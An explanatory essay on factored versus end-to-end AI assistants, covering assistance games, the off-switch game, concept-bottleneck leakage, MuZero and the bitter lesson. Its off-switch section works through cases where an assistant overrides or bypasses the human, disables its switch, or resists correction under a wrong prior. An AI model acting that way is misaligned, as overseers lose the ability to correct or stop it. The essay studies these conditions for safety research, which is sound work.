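# Factored and end-to-end AI assistants: which components can stay inspectable and competitive

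## Assistance games, the off-switch result and the parts of an assistant

An AI assistant acts on a person's behalf, for example by answering questions, writing code or fetching things around a house. At first it usually doesn't know everything the person wants, so it has to learn the rest as it works. Engineers can build one in two broad ways. A factored assistant has separate components for the goals the person might have, the probability of each goal, the way people act on their goals, and the choice of what to do next, and it uses those components to make its decisions. An end-to-end assistant is a single neural network that learns to turn observations into actions, and its training doesn't require any part of the network to represent a goal, a belief or a plan.

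The difference between factored and end-to-end assistants is relevant to safety. The off-switch game, a simple mathematical model, shows when an assistant has a reason to let a person switch it off. The proof uses quantities that a factored assistant stores separately and that an end-to-end assistant may or may not compute.

The mathematics of assistance games grew out of a criticism of how AI research defines its problem. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes a "standard model" in which people write down an objective and the machine optimises it. This works for chess, but outside artificial settings people rarely manage to state everything they care about, and a capable machine with an incomplete objective has reason to stop anyone who might interfere. Russell proposes instead that the machine should serve the person's objective while remaining uncertain what that objective is.

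### Two players and one reward

In an assistance game, a human and an assistant share one reward function that only the human knows at the start. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the game formally, with a set of world states $s$, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how the state changes when both act, and a set $\Theta$ of possible goals. The reward $R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$ depends on the state, the human's action, the assistant's action and the true goal $\theta$. A starting distribution $P_0$ assigns probabilities to initial states and goals, and a discount factor makes later rewards count for less.

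The game begins with a draw from $P_0$, which sets the first state and the goal. Both players know this distribution, but only the human sees the goal. At every step, both players observe the state, act, see the other's action and receive the same reward. Sharing a reward doesn't mean copying the human's behaviour. A robot that infers from someone's mornings that she wants coffee should make her a cup, not start wanting coffee itself.

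The human is a player in the game, so she has a reason to teach the robot what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which the human can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and a staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.52 and the robot begins by treating all values of $\theta$ as equally likely. If she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers that $\theta$ is above one half, estimates it at 0.75 on average, and makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04 on her own items, but the robot infers that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50.

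### Beliefs, and planning on them

The robot's inference in that example is a case of Bayes' rule. Write $b(\theta)$ for the probability the assistant currently gives to goal $\theta$. After it sees the human take action $a_H$ in state $s$, the new belief is

$$b'(\theta) \;\propto\; \pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta)\; b(\theta).$$

On the first step, $b(\theta)$ is the prior. The other factor, $\pi_H$, is the human model, which gives the probability that a person with goal $\theta$ would do what this person just did. A common choice is the noisily rational (or Boltzmann) model, $\pi_H \propto \exp(\beta Q)$, where $Q$ is how well things are expected to go for her after the action and $\beta$ sets how reliably she picks good actions. With a large $\beta$ she almost never makes a mistake, and at $\beta = 0$ her choices carry no information about her goal.

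*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) uses a toy kitchen to show how much that factor matters. The human wants soup, the robot starts out believing she wants salad, and at one point she waits instead of adding spinach. To illustrate with made-up numbers, say the robot initially gives soup a 20% probability and salad 80%. Under its model of the human, a salad-maker who knows the robot is watching would add the spinach nine times in ten, while a soup-maker would wait nine times in ten. When she waits, soup gets a weight of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and salad gets 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the robot's belief in soup rises to about 69%. If people in the model instead act as though the robot already knew the recipe, so that waiting is about equally likely for either dish, the belief stays at about 20% and the robot goes on making salad. In the paper's two-recipe demonstration,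 the human's actions were the same in both conditions, and only the robot that expected her to be informative finished the right dish.

With four recipes and a fairly reliable human ($\beta = 5$), the computed success rate was 97% when the human acts informatively and the robot interprets her actions that way. The rate was 46% when she acts as a lone expert and the robot interprets her actions as a lone expert's. With a very noisy human ($\beta = 1$), both rates were low, at 29% and 24% respectively.

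The human's best action depends on what the robot will infer from it, and the robot's inference depends on how she chooses, so Fisac and colleagues solve for the two together. Fixing the human model in advance takes less computation and turns the game into a planning problem for the assistant alone. The human becomes part of the environment, but her behaviour still depends on a goal, $\theta$, that the assistant cannot observe directly. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, call this instance an assistance POMDP. Solving it involves weighing actions that earn reward now against actions that reveal something about the goal.

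Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a related result for the full game: some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief about $\theta$. This matters for factored designs because an assistant that compresses everything it has learned about the person's goal into one explicit belief loses nothing in principle. In practice it may lose a lot, since exact POMDP planning is intractable in general and the space of human goals is enormous. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) makes some progress by giving the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game, with an approximation guarantee of $1-1/e$ (about 63%) relative to the best joint policies in hindsight. Its general result works with any "no-regret" learner on the assistant's side, meaning one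 whose average shortfall against the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero. Such a learner needn't hold an explicit belief about goals.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, cut the assistance game down to a single decision. The assistant has a candidate action in mind, worth $U$ to the human, and doesn't know $U$. It has three moves:

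- act at once, bypassing the human, which yields $U$;
- announce the action and wait, so that the human either lets it go ahead (yielding $U$) or switches the assistant off (yielding 0);
- switch itself off, which yields 0.

Let $p(U)$ be the chance that the human lets an action of value $U$ go ahead. The incentive to wait is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

$$\Delta = E[p(U)\,U] - \max(E[U],\, 0).$$

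A positive $\Delta$ means the assistant does best, by its own estimate of what is good for the human, to defer to her, which here means leaving the off switch working and letting her decide. The main theorem concerns a rational human, who allows the action when $U$ is at least zero and stops it otherwise. Waiting then gets all of the good outcomes and none of the bad ones, so $\Delta$ can't be negative. It is strictly positive whenever the assistant gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, so even a very confident assistant should wait if it isn't certain. The same reasoning applies to free information in general, since asking someone who knows the answer never hurts a decision-maker who can use the reply.

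An assistant might think an action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. Waiting for a rational human yields 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, because she blocks the action when it is bad, so $\Delta$ is 7 − 1 = 6.

Suppose instead that the human errs 20% of the time, whether the action is good or bad. She lets a good action through with probability 0.8, which adds 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6, and a bad one with probability 0.2, which subtracts 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 1.2. Waiting yields 4.4, and $\Delta$ drops to 3.4. The assistant still defers, and with these stakes it would keep deferring until her error rate reached about 46%.

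The result also flips if we change the assistant's belief instead of the human. If the assistant is certain that the action is worth +10, acting yields 10, while waiting for the same human yields 8, because one time in five she stops something good. $\Delta$ is then −2, and the assistant bypasses her. With a 20% error rate and these payoffs, the assistant stops waiting once its confidence in the good outcome passes 8/9, or about 89%. Below one third, it switches itself off without asking. Overriding her is sensible if the assistant is 95% sure and that confidence is justified, but an assistant that is 95% sure because of a bug in its model will do the same calculation and override her too.

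For a bell-curve belief about $U$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues separate the two forces:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[p'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $p'(U)$ measures how sharply the human's permission changes with the action's real value, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term grows with the assistant's uncertainty and with how well her choices track value. The second is what the assistant would expect to lose if the switch went off at random. If her choices have nothing to do with $U$, they carry no information about whether the action is good, so the first term is zero and the assistant never gains by waiting.

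Not everyone should have a working off switch, and the model gives the same result. The paper's example is an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Daniel Filan, interviewing Hadfield-Menell on the podcast AXRP, called this selective deference "calculated deference" and said it made him nervous, because an assistant that defers only when it calculates that it should can get the calculation wrong. Hadfield-Menell replied that calculated deference suits cases where the designers have captured the relevant features of the decision. Where they haven't, he said, plain obedience is the better policy, at least for a long initial period.

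An obvious fix is to make the assistant more uncertain than the evidence warrants. This works, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the assistant delivers the most value when its uncertainty matches the correct Bayesian answer, and less value as designers inflate that uncertainty further. Worryingly, the loss is steeper when the assistant has more actions to choose among.

The proof also assumes that the human's decision is the only source of information about $U$. If the assistant had another source, it might disable the switch, learn more about $U$, and then decide what to do. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists this assumption, calibrated uncertainty and an informative human as conditions of the result. It also cites Carey's finding that an assistant with a wrong prior can resist correction within the framework.

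### What the result refers to

Four components do the work in the worked example, and each number in it belongs to one of them.

- The hypothesis space is the set of candidate goals the assistant can consider. Here it contains "+10" and "−20", and it determines which mistakes the assistant can imagine making.
- The prior gives each candidate its probability before the human does anything (0.7 and 0.3), and so supplies the uncertainty that makes asking worthwhile.
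- The human model says how a person with a given goal would act. It contributes the 20% error rate, and with it the assistant's reason to treat a hand on the switch as evidence.
- The planner turns beliefs into a choice. In the example it compares three averages; in a longer task it might search over thousands of possible futures.

If "−20" is removed from the hypothesis space, the assistant becomes certain of +10 and bypasses the human. The prior, the human model and the planner cannot restore the missing possibility. Someone has to specify these parts correctly, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that the assistance game replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with the problem of specifying a prior over reward functions. This can still be an improvement, because if a factored assistant actually decides through these four parts, an auditor can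 check before deployment whether "this action does harm" is among the possibilities it considers.

None of the theorems requires an assistant to have separate parts, though. In the formal game, an assistant's strategy is a function from the history it has seen to an action, and a single network can implement that function without containing a readable belief. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP in 2021 that assistance games are primarily an analytical tool. He didn't expect that building a system at the time as the solution to one would meaningfully reduce existential risk, because the inference methods then available couldn't track the right kinds of uncertainty.

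Commercial assistants are generally not trained through assistance games. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the dominant recipe for general assistants as pretraining on large amounts of data, then imitation of good responses, then reinforcement learning from human ratings. They object that the last stage doesn't encourage a model to stay uncertain about what its user wants. Russell predicted in 2022 that the coming decade would bring a swing back from end-to-end deep learning to modular systems with well-defined meanings, and added that the modules could be learned from data. Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", the 2019 claim that general methods which use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, suggests the opposite. The off-switch result identifies what an assistant must believe about its own goals and about the person at the switch before it has a reason to defer.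 It remains an open question whether an assistant competitive enough for developers to choose will hold those beliefs in components that anyone can find and check.

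## What "factored" and "inspectable" mean

Hand-built versus learned, modular versus monolithic, and transparent versus opaque are three separate distinctions, though debates about AI design often treat them as one. Programmers may have written a factored assistant's components, or training may have produced them, and in either case people may or may not be able to read them.

### Hand-written or learned, split or whole, readable or not

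A system can be factored without all of its parts being inspectable, as two game-playing programs from Google DeepMind show. AlphaZero plays chess, shogi and Go using Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a planning method that simulates many action sequences and favours those that score well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that AlphaZero's search relies on known rules, so a game engine computes the exact board that follows any legal move. Its successor, MuZero, also uses MCTS, but with a network that has learned to predict what follows a move. Both programs keep the model of the game separate from the planner, but a programmer can read only AlphaZero's model.

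Learning doesn't always make a component unreadable, though. A small decision tree comes out of training too, and anyone can follow its questions down to the answer. All eight combinations exist:

| Origin | Split into parts? | Readable? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Yes | Yes | A toy kitchen robot with a recipe list, a human model and a solver |
| Hand-written | Yes | No | A large program that users have only as machine code |
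| Hand-written | No | Yes | A thermostat's single rule |
| Hand-written | No | No | A tangled script in which any line can change any variable |
| Learned | Yes | Yes | An additive model, which sums one fitted curve per feature |
| Learned | Yes | No | MuZero |
| Learned | No | Yes | A small decision tree |
| Learned | No | No | A large language model that answers directly |

Most real systems are mixtures, so the labels work better for single components than for whole systems. AlphaZero, for example, uses hand-written game rules and a trained network that evaluates positions.

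A system split into modules isn't necessarily readable. In *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, Luthra (2026) proposes separate modules for vision, sound and language, and argues that engineers could inspect and debug each module's output independently. But the modules would communicate through a shared space of learned vectors, and knowing that a vector came from the vision module doesn't make it readable. Luthra also points out that engineers often still train modular designs end to end. One example is neural module networks, which assemble small networks to answer a question about a picture.

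### Four tests

Being able to read a component isn't enough for an auditor who wants to rely on it. An inspectable component has to pass four tests:

- Reading: a person can tell what the component contains.
- Dependence: the system's ordinary decisions really use that content.
- No bypass: no other route carries the same information to the decision.
- Editing: changing the content changes behaviour in the way the person predicted.

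The probability in the off-switch example passes all of them. An auditor can read that the assistant gives the good outcome a 70% chance, and can see that the comparison of expected values uses this number and no other estimate of that chance. She can also calculate how far the number would have to rise before the assistant acted without waiting.

Without the reading test, a component could pass just because people can steer it. *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* (Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman, 2026) distinguishes interpretability from controllability. In activation steering, for example, engineers add a chosen vector to a network's internal activity, and its behaviour shifts in a fairly predictable direction. Suppose they do this at a layer through which all the information must pass. The output depends on the layer and the edits work, but nobody can tell from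 looking at the layer whether the network represents the possibility "this action does harm".

The dependence test identifies components that only display information. Imagine a kitchen robot that follows a fixed script while its screen shows "soup 69%". The script contains no belief about recipes, so the information on the screen isn't carried anywhere else. Editing also works, because if someone types a different recipe into the screen, an override makes the robot cook it. But until someone does that, the screen has no effect on what the robot cooks, and checking it in advance wouldn't help anyone predict what the robot will do.

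Now suppose the robot's planner does use the belief, but also receives the camera picture, from which it can infer the recipe again. The belief is readable, and changing it to 95% salad produces a salad. But the planner could still use the picture to bypass the belief and pursue a goal that the belief rules out, so deleting a dangerous goal from the belief would not reliably stop the robot from pursuing it.

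The editing test detects a subtler fault. Suppose the planner sees only the probability of soup, and engineers trained the planner together with the network that produces that number. Training could turn the last decimal place into a code, so that 0.69 means "soup, and she is in a hurry" while 0.68 means "soup, and she has time". The number is still readable, the planner uses it, and no information reaches the planner by another route. But an operator who changes the number to 0.70 would also unknowingly tell the planner something about the user's schedule.

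### Leakage in concept-bottleneck models

Researchers call that fault leakage and have measured it in concept-bottleneck models, which must predict named concepts before the answer. Given a photograph of a bird, one network scores concepts such as "black wings", and a second predicts the species from those scores. A user can correct a wrong score and see how the answer changes.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with concepts that should have been useless. The task was to say whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and the concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". They trained the concept network first, froze it, and then trained a second network on the two concept scores. The second network was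 right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The "is a 4" score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the scores reflected the general shape of the digit.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent yes-or-no concepts, and the task was to say whether at least two were true. Their model had scores for only two of the concepts, and they trained both stages together. It reached an AUC of 0.999 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while a network given the true values of the same two concepts reached 0.875. Information about the missing concept had leaked into the other two scores. A spare unlabelled unit didn't reliably capture that information.

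Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned this into a measurement. For a true concept $c_i$, its predicted score $\hat c_i$ and the answer $y$, their concepts-task leakage is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Here $I$ is how much information one quantity gives about another and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer, so the measure is the information about the answer that the score carries beyond what the concept provides. A companion measure does the same for pairs of concepts. Leakage between concepts can let old information bypass a correction. If the "black wings" score also contains information about beak length, correcting the beak-length score leaves the old information in the "black wings" score.

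Ordinary accuracy tests can miss all of this. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on coloured 3D shapes, both of which scored 100% on the concepts and the task. When they replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model did as well as a final stage trained on true concepts, and the other fell 67 percentage points short. The models differed in how much weight training put on getting the concepts right. More weight reduced leakage, but never to zero in models that kept graded scores.

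Rounding each score to yes or no removes most of the room for hidden codes, but it can also greatly reduce accuracy. On one synthetic task in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), a network averaged 99.5% accuracy with graded scores and 48.6% with rounded ones.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured this tradeoff more widely. They left some relevant attributes off the concept list and added a training penalty for any information in a concept's representation beyond the concept itself. The table compares an ordinary model with one trained with the strongest penalty. "Leaked" is the average share of the uncertainty about the omitted attributes that the representation removes beyond what the concepts already remove.

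| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strict | Leaked, ordinary | Leaked, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (synthetic factors) | 99.9% | 24.9% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Shapes3D (synthetic factors) | 100.0% | 30.1% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 73.8% | 70.5% | 18.5% | 17.6% |
| CUB (birds) | 77.6% | 73.5% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 91.1% | 88.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

On the two synthetic datasets, most of the accuracy came from information outside the concepts. On photographs, the strict models seem to lose much less accuracy, two to four points. But the CIFAR-10 result is less encouraging than it seems, because the strict model there still leaked almost as much as the ordinary one. Almudévar and colleagues don't regard the lower accuracy as a defect, because the strict models predict the concepts about as well and rely less on information outside them.

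*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It argues that real concept lists are almost always incomplete, so a model with no leakage will usually be too inaccurate to use. The paper's main example is a model with 22 bird concepts and 500 unlabelled units. Training penalizes errors the model makes when given the true value of every concept, which pushes it to keep using the concepts. The model reached 73.3% accuracy, against 47.6% for a strict model with the same 22 concepts, and predicted the concepts about as well as the strict model did. Correcting its concept predictions also improved its answers.

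This model passes the reading, dependence and editing tests for its 22 concepts and fails the bypass test. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that the model uses concepts much as the strict model does, since on average the two models share 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species. That is reassuring about the concepts, but the extra 26 points of accuracy still came through unnamed units. A partial explanation may be good enough for identifying birds, but not for an auditor who wants to rule out a harmful goal, because the goal could be in the other 500 units.

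A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied the two measures from Parisini and colleagues to four architectures, with one training run each. An energy-based model, which scores how well concepts and answers fit together, had almost no leakage (0.0017 and 0.0000, against 0.0523 and 0.0124 for an ordinary concept-bottleneck model). Its concepts were clean because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from them, so it failed the dependence test. Almudévar and colleagues examined the internal representation of the same type of model on Shapes3D and found 47% leakage, more than double the ordinary model's. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) offers another measure, tested mainly on synthetic data, and reports that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it.

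### MuZero's learned model

Unlike concept-bottleneck models, which at least begin with named concepts, MuZero plans over unnamed internal states. One network turns the current observation into a hidden state, another predicts the next hidden state and the reward after an action, and a third estimates how good a state is and which actions look promising. MCTS then builds a tree of hidden states. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the 2019 paper that introduced MuZero, states that the hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". Training only requires the states to predict rewards, values and good actions.

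*Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) found that the sequences of states MuZero predicts usually drift away from the states it computes from real observations. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) tried to make the states readable by training a decoder to turn them back into pictures. It worked well in Go and Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row. In the Atari games, the pictures left out the ball in Breakout and blurred the ghosts in Ms. Pacman, and they got worse as MuZero predicted further ahead. Adding the decoder did little harm to MuZero's performance, which improved slightly in both board games and was mixed in the three Atari games.

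The decoded search trees contained impossible positions. In Gomoku, MuZero's search included placing stones on occupied points and playing on after someone had already won. Its estimates of who was winning still stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. Guei and colleagues think planning survives such errors because MCTS averages many estimates, which cancels some of the mistakes. But performance in Breakout and Ms. Pacman fell once the search ran to thousands of simulations.

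An auditor who reads such a tree could also misjudge how much it matters. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 80 agents across Breakout and two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The learned model was most accurate for action sequences the agent was already likely to choose. They then removed the network's suggestions about promising actions, so that the search treated all actions equally, and replaced the network's value estimates with simulated play. Search with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. Even with the suggestions restored, search in Breakout did no better than following them directly.

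MuZero is therefore factored but only partly inspectable. Programmers can read the search procedure, and a decoder makes some board positions legible. The suggestions are a bypass, because they let information influence the move without passing through the simulated futures. Guei and colleagues decoded the hidden states but didn't edit them, so their experiments don't show whether moving a stone in a decoded position would change the chosen move as expected.

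### Language models that pass messages

A developer can also build a factored assistant from calls to a language model. One call lists the goals a user might have, another assigns probabilities to them, and a third chooses an action. The messages between components are plain text that a person can read, but each call still runs an opaque network. A message might contain "soup 69%" without a trustworthy account of how the model arrived at that number.

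The messages can fail the other tests too. The last call's action might not depend on the probabilities at all. If that call also receives the original conversation, it can infer the user's goal from there and ignore the list. The developer could withhold the conversation, but then the last call would lose every detail that the earlier calls left out, much as a strict bottleneck does when its list of concepts is incomplete. Wording can also carry extra information, so a fixed list of goals with rounded probabilities leaves less room for leakage than free text. The developer can easily run the editing test by changing "soup" to "salad" in the message, repeating the last call over many conversations, and counting how often the action changes as predicted.

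### Does readability cost accuracy?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has argued since 2019 that people are too quick to assume that interpretable models must be less accurate. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and test results. Many different models often fit such data about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. An interpretable model can also help people find errors in their data and build a better model.

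The review by Seet and colleagues supports this for tables of data. Additive models predict an outcome with

$$y = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n),$$

so a person can plot the contribution of each feature separately. These models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly when the dataset is small. Gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones, generally beat deep networks there. That is only partial support for Rudin, since a sum of many trees is harder to read than a single tree.

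Images and language differ from spreadsheets because the meaning of a pixel or a word depends on its neighbours, while the columns of a spreadsheet can be swapped without losing anything. An additive model needs extra terms to represent the interactions between neighbours, and the number of possible terms grows very quickly. Trees that split on one feature at a time have a similar limit. Seet and colleagues also describe a training method that makes neural networks more modular with only a slight loss of performance, but the evidence comes from small tasks.

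In tests on bird photographs by Almudévar and colleagues, an ordinary concept-bottleneck model scored 77.6% and an unconstrained network 77.4%. But the model's concepts leaked, meaning they carried information beyond what they were supposed to represent, and under the strictest penalty accuracy fell to 73.5%. The first result seems to support Rudin's position, but whether interpretability reduces accuracy depends on which of the four tests the interpretable model passes.

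Keeping an assistant's components inspectable probably reduces performance more for some than for others. A prior over forty named goals is a small table, and keeping it readable may reduce performance only slightly if the list is nearly complete. The component that interprets what a user says has to work with language, where simple readable models have done worst.

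## The bitter-lesson argument, premise by premise

A developer might accept an inspectable assistant that is a few points less accurate than its rival, but would find it much harder to accept a gap that grows every year. The best-known reason to expect a growing gap is the bitter lesson. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, looks back on 70 years of AI research and finds that general methods that use more computation won by a large margin.

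Researchers usually work as if the available computing power were fixed. If it were, the quickest way to improve a program would be to add what they know about the problem. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computing power becomes available. A program built around expert knowledge often can't make much use of the extra computing power, because that knowledge makes the method more complicated and harder to scale.

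In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had been encoding human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with a value function (an estimate of how good a position is) that they learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, using much more computation. Deep learning later used even more computation and less human knowledge. Early vision programs searched images for edges and simple solid shapes. Modern networks have little built in beyond convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image.

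Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. He also argues that the contents of minds are too complex for people to write down, so designers should build in only the methods that can discover them. He writes that knowledge and computation have conflicted in practice, because time spent on one leaves less for the other and researchers become attached to their approach. He doesn't claim that they must conflict.

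### The argument against factored assistants

The essay doesn't discuss assistants or safety. Applied to factored assistants, it leads to the following argument:

1. Computation keeps getting cheaper.
2. General methods that use this computation overtake built-in knowledge.
3. Explicit priors, hypothesis spaces and human models are built-in knowledge.
4. So general methods will overtake factored assistants.
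5. Developers deploy whatever performs best.
6. So safety arguments that rest on those components will not apply to the assistants people actually use.

The argument works only if "built-in knowledge" has the same meaning in premises 2 and 3. In Sutton's cases it means things like chess strategy and edge detectors, and it isn't obvious that a slot for "the user's goal" is the same kind of thing.

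### Cheaper computation

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton six days later in *A Better Lesson* (2019), objecting, among other things, that Moore's law is slowing down. He wrote that some computer architects were reporting that the doubling time for computation on a single chip was moving from one year to twenty. At a twenty-year doubling time, computation grows by a factor of about 1.4 over a decade, compared with about 100 at the 18-month doubling time Sutton still used in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

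But companies can also buy more chips. Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview, gives Russell's estimate that AI investment will total about $3 trillion over 2026–2028. Spending can't grow exponentially for long, but it can offset slow chips for some years. Power is a tighter limit for robots. Brooks estimated that the computers in a self-driving car use about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 watts for a human brain, so a household robot may not be able to run the network that a data centre can.

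More computation also doesn't always produce more of the right data. AlphaZero could generate as many training games as its computing power allowed because it had the exact rules of chess. An assistant can't find out what a particular person wants by playing against itself. Sutton similarly argued on the Sequoia podcast that synthetic data can't show what is going on in other people's minds. A good prior is more valuable when evidence about one person is scarce, but a network trained on a million earlier users can also contain one, in a form that people may not be able to read.

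### Where the human design went

General methods came out ahead in all four of Sutton's cases, but he picked the cases to illustrate the pattern. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), that the lesson is an empirical observation about one period of history and doesn't have to apply to the next 70 years. Some successes also fit the lesson less neatly. According to the Stellar Moments summary, Russell's example is AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, which he describes as carefully engineered machine learning built on domain knowledge.

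Brooks's main objection is that human design moves elsewhere rather than disappearing. People designed convolutional networks around the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and making a network learn this from scratch would multiply the cost of training. People also choose the architecture, training procedure and labels. Brooks gives the example of a stop sign with pieces of tape on it, which one network classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person wouldn't make this mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. Engineers could build in colour constancy, the ability to recognise a colour under different lighting, or they could collect and label enough images for the network to learn it. Brooks counts both as building in knowledge, and he wants the comparison to include the total human effort and energy each requires.

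He is right that people still do a great deal of design, and Sutton's own account of vision makes an exception for convolution. But this is of limited help to someone who wants inspectable components, because human knowledge has often moved to places where an auditor can no longer read it. A programmer who writes an edge detector can say what it detects, while an engineer who selects a training set and a network architecture may put just as much thought into the system and still be unable to say which goals it will consider.

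Convolution suggests which kind of built-in structure lasts. It encodes the assumption that objects can appear anywhere, without specifying what the objects are. A commenter on Brooks's post wrote that the trick is to encode knowledge that "constrains incorrect solutions but not correct solutions", and added that it is not at all obvious how to do that.

### Fixing the content or fixing the slot

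Engineers can write the content of a component themselves, or they can decide only that the component will exist and let training fill it. The kitchen robot from the earlier soup-and-salad example could be built either way:

| Component | People write the content | People fix only the slot |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 20% soup, 80% salad | Probabilities fitted to many users' past requests |
| Hypothesis space | A list of four recipes | Goals proposed by a trained network |
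| Human model | A formula for a noisily rational cook | A network trained to predict what people with a given goal do |
| Planner | A script for each recipe | Search over possible futures, guided by learned estimates |

Sutton's cases count against the middle column. A list of recipes and a one-line formula for human behaviour are hand-designed parts of an assistant, as edge detectors were of vision systems, and his essay warns specifically against looking for simple ways to think about "multiple agents".

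The right-hand column builds in much less, but it still assumes that a person has a goal and that the goal can be separated from the way she pursues it. In the basic assistance game, the goal also stays fixed. In 2022, Russell raised the problem that people's preferences change with experience, and that a machine might gradually shape them into preferences that are easier to satisfy. Suppose someone wants soup, but wants salad after hearing the robot praise it for an hour. If the robot's model allows only one fixed goal, the robot may infer that she wanted salad all along. More data wouldn't fix this, because the model can't represent a change of goal. Engineers could allow goals to change over time, but they would first have to realise that this was necessary.

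So conclusion 4 is well supported for assistants with hand-written content, but much less so for assistants that learn their content. Speech recognition comes closest to testing the second kind. The statistical recognisers that won in Sutton's account typically had separate models for sounds and for sequences of words, and learned much of the content of both from data. Deep learning later replaced many of them with networks that had less built-in structure. This suggests that fixed slots can hold a system back. However, a word sequence is easier to learn end to end than a person's goals, because recordings come with transcripts and there is no equivalent record of what a person wants.

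Premise 3 rightly leaves out the planner, because an explicit planner is a form of search, one of the two methods Sutton favours, and more computation lets it examine more futures. The planner's weak point is its model of the world and of the person in it, which it needs because it lacks the exact rules that chess programs have. If that model is wrong, a more powerful search may just get better at finding plans that work only in the model.

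### Sutton's own agent

Sutton's designs for agents have named parts. The common model he described to Patel has four: a policy that chooses actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception component that represents the current situation, and a transition model that predicts the consequences of actions.

His more recent proposal is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture* describes an agent that constructs a feature of its experience and sets itself a subtask based on that feature. The agent then learns a way of behaving that solves the subtask (an option), learns a model of what the option leads to, and plans with that model. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he illustrated the idea at MIT with a video of a baby exploring toys and trying to make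 one repeat its sound. For an OaK agent, the sound could be the feature, repeating it could be the subtask, and shaking the toy could be the option. Once the agent has learned that shaking produces the sound, it can include shaking in longer plans.

In OaK, Sutton decides which components exist and how they connect, and leaves their content to learning. He told the MIT audience that the core of such a design might take about five pages of code. So Sutton, who wrote the bitter lesson, doesn't think it rules out components. But OaK isn't evidence that components win, because he acknowledged that he has no large-scale examples. The design also depends on reliable continual learning, in which an agent keeps learning throughout its life without losing what it already knows, and he said the field doesn't have this yet.

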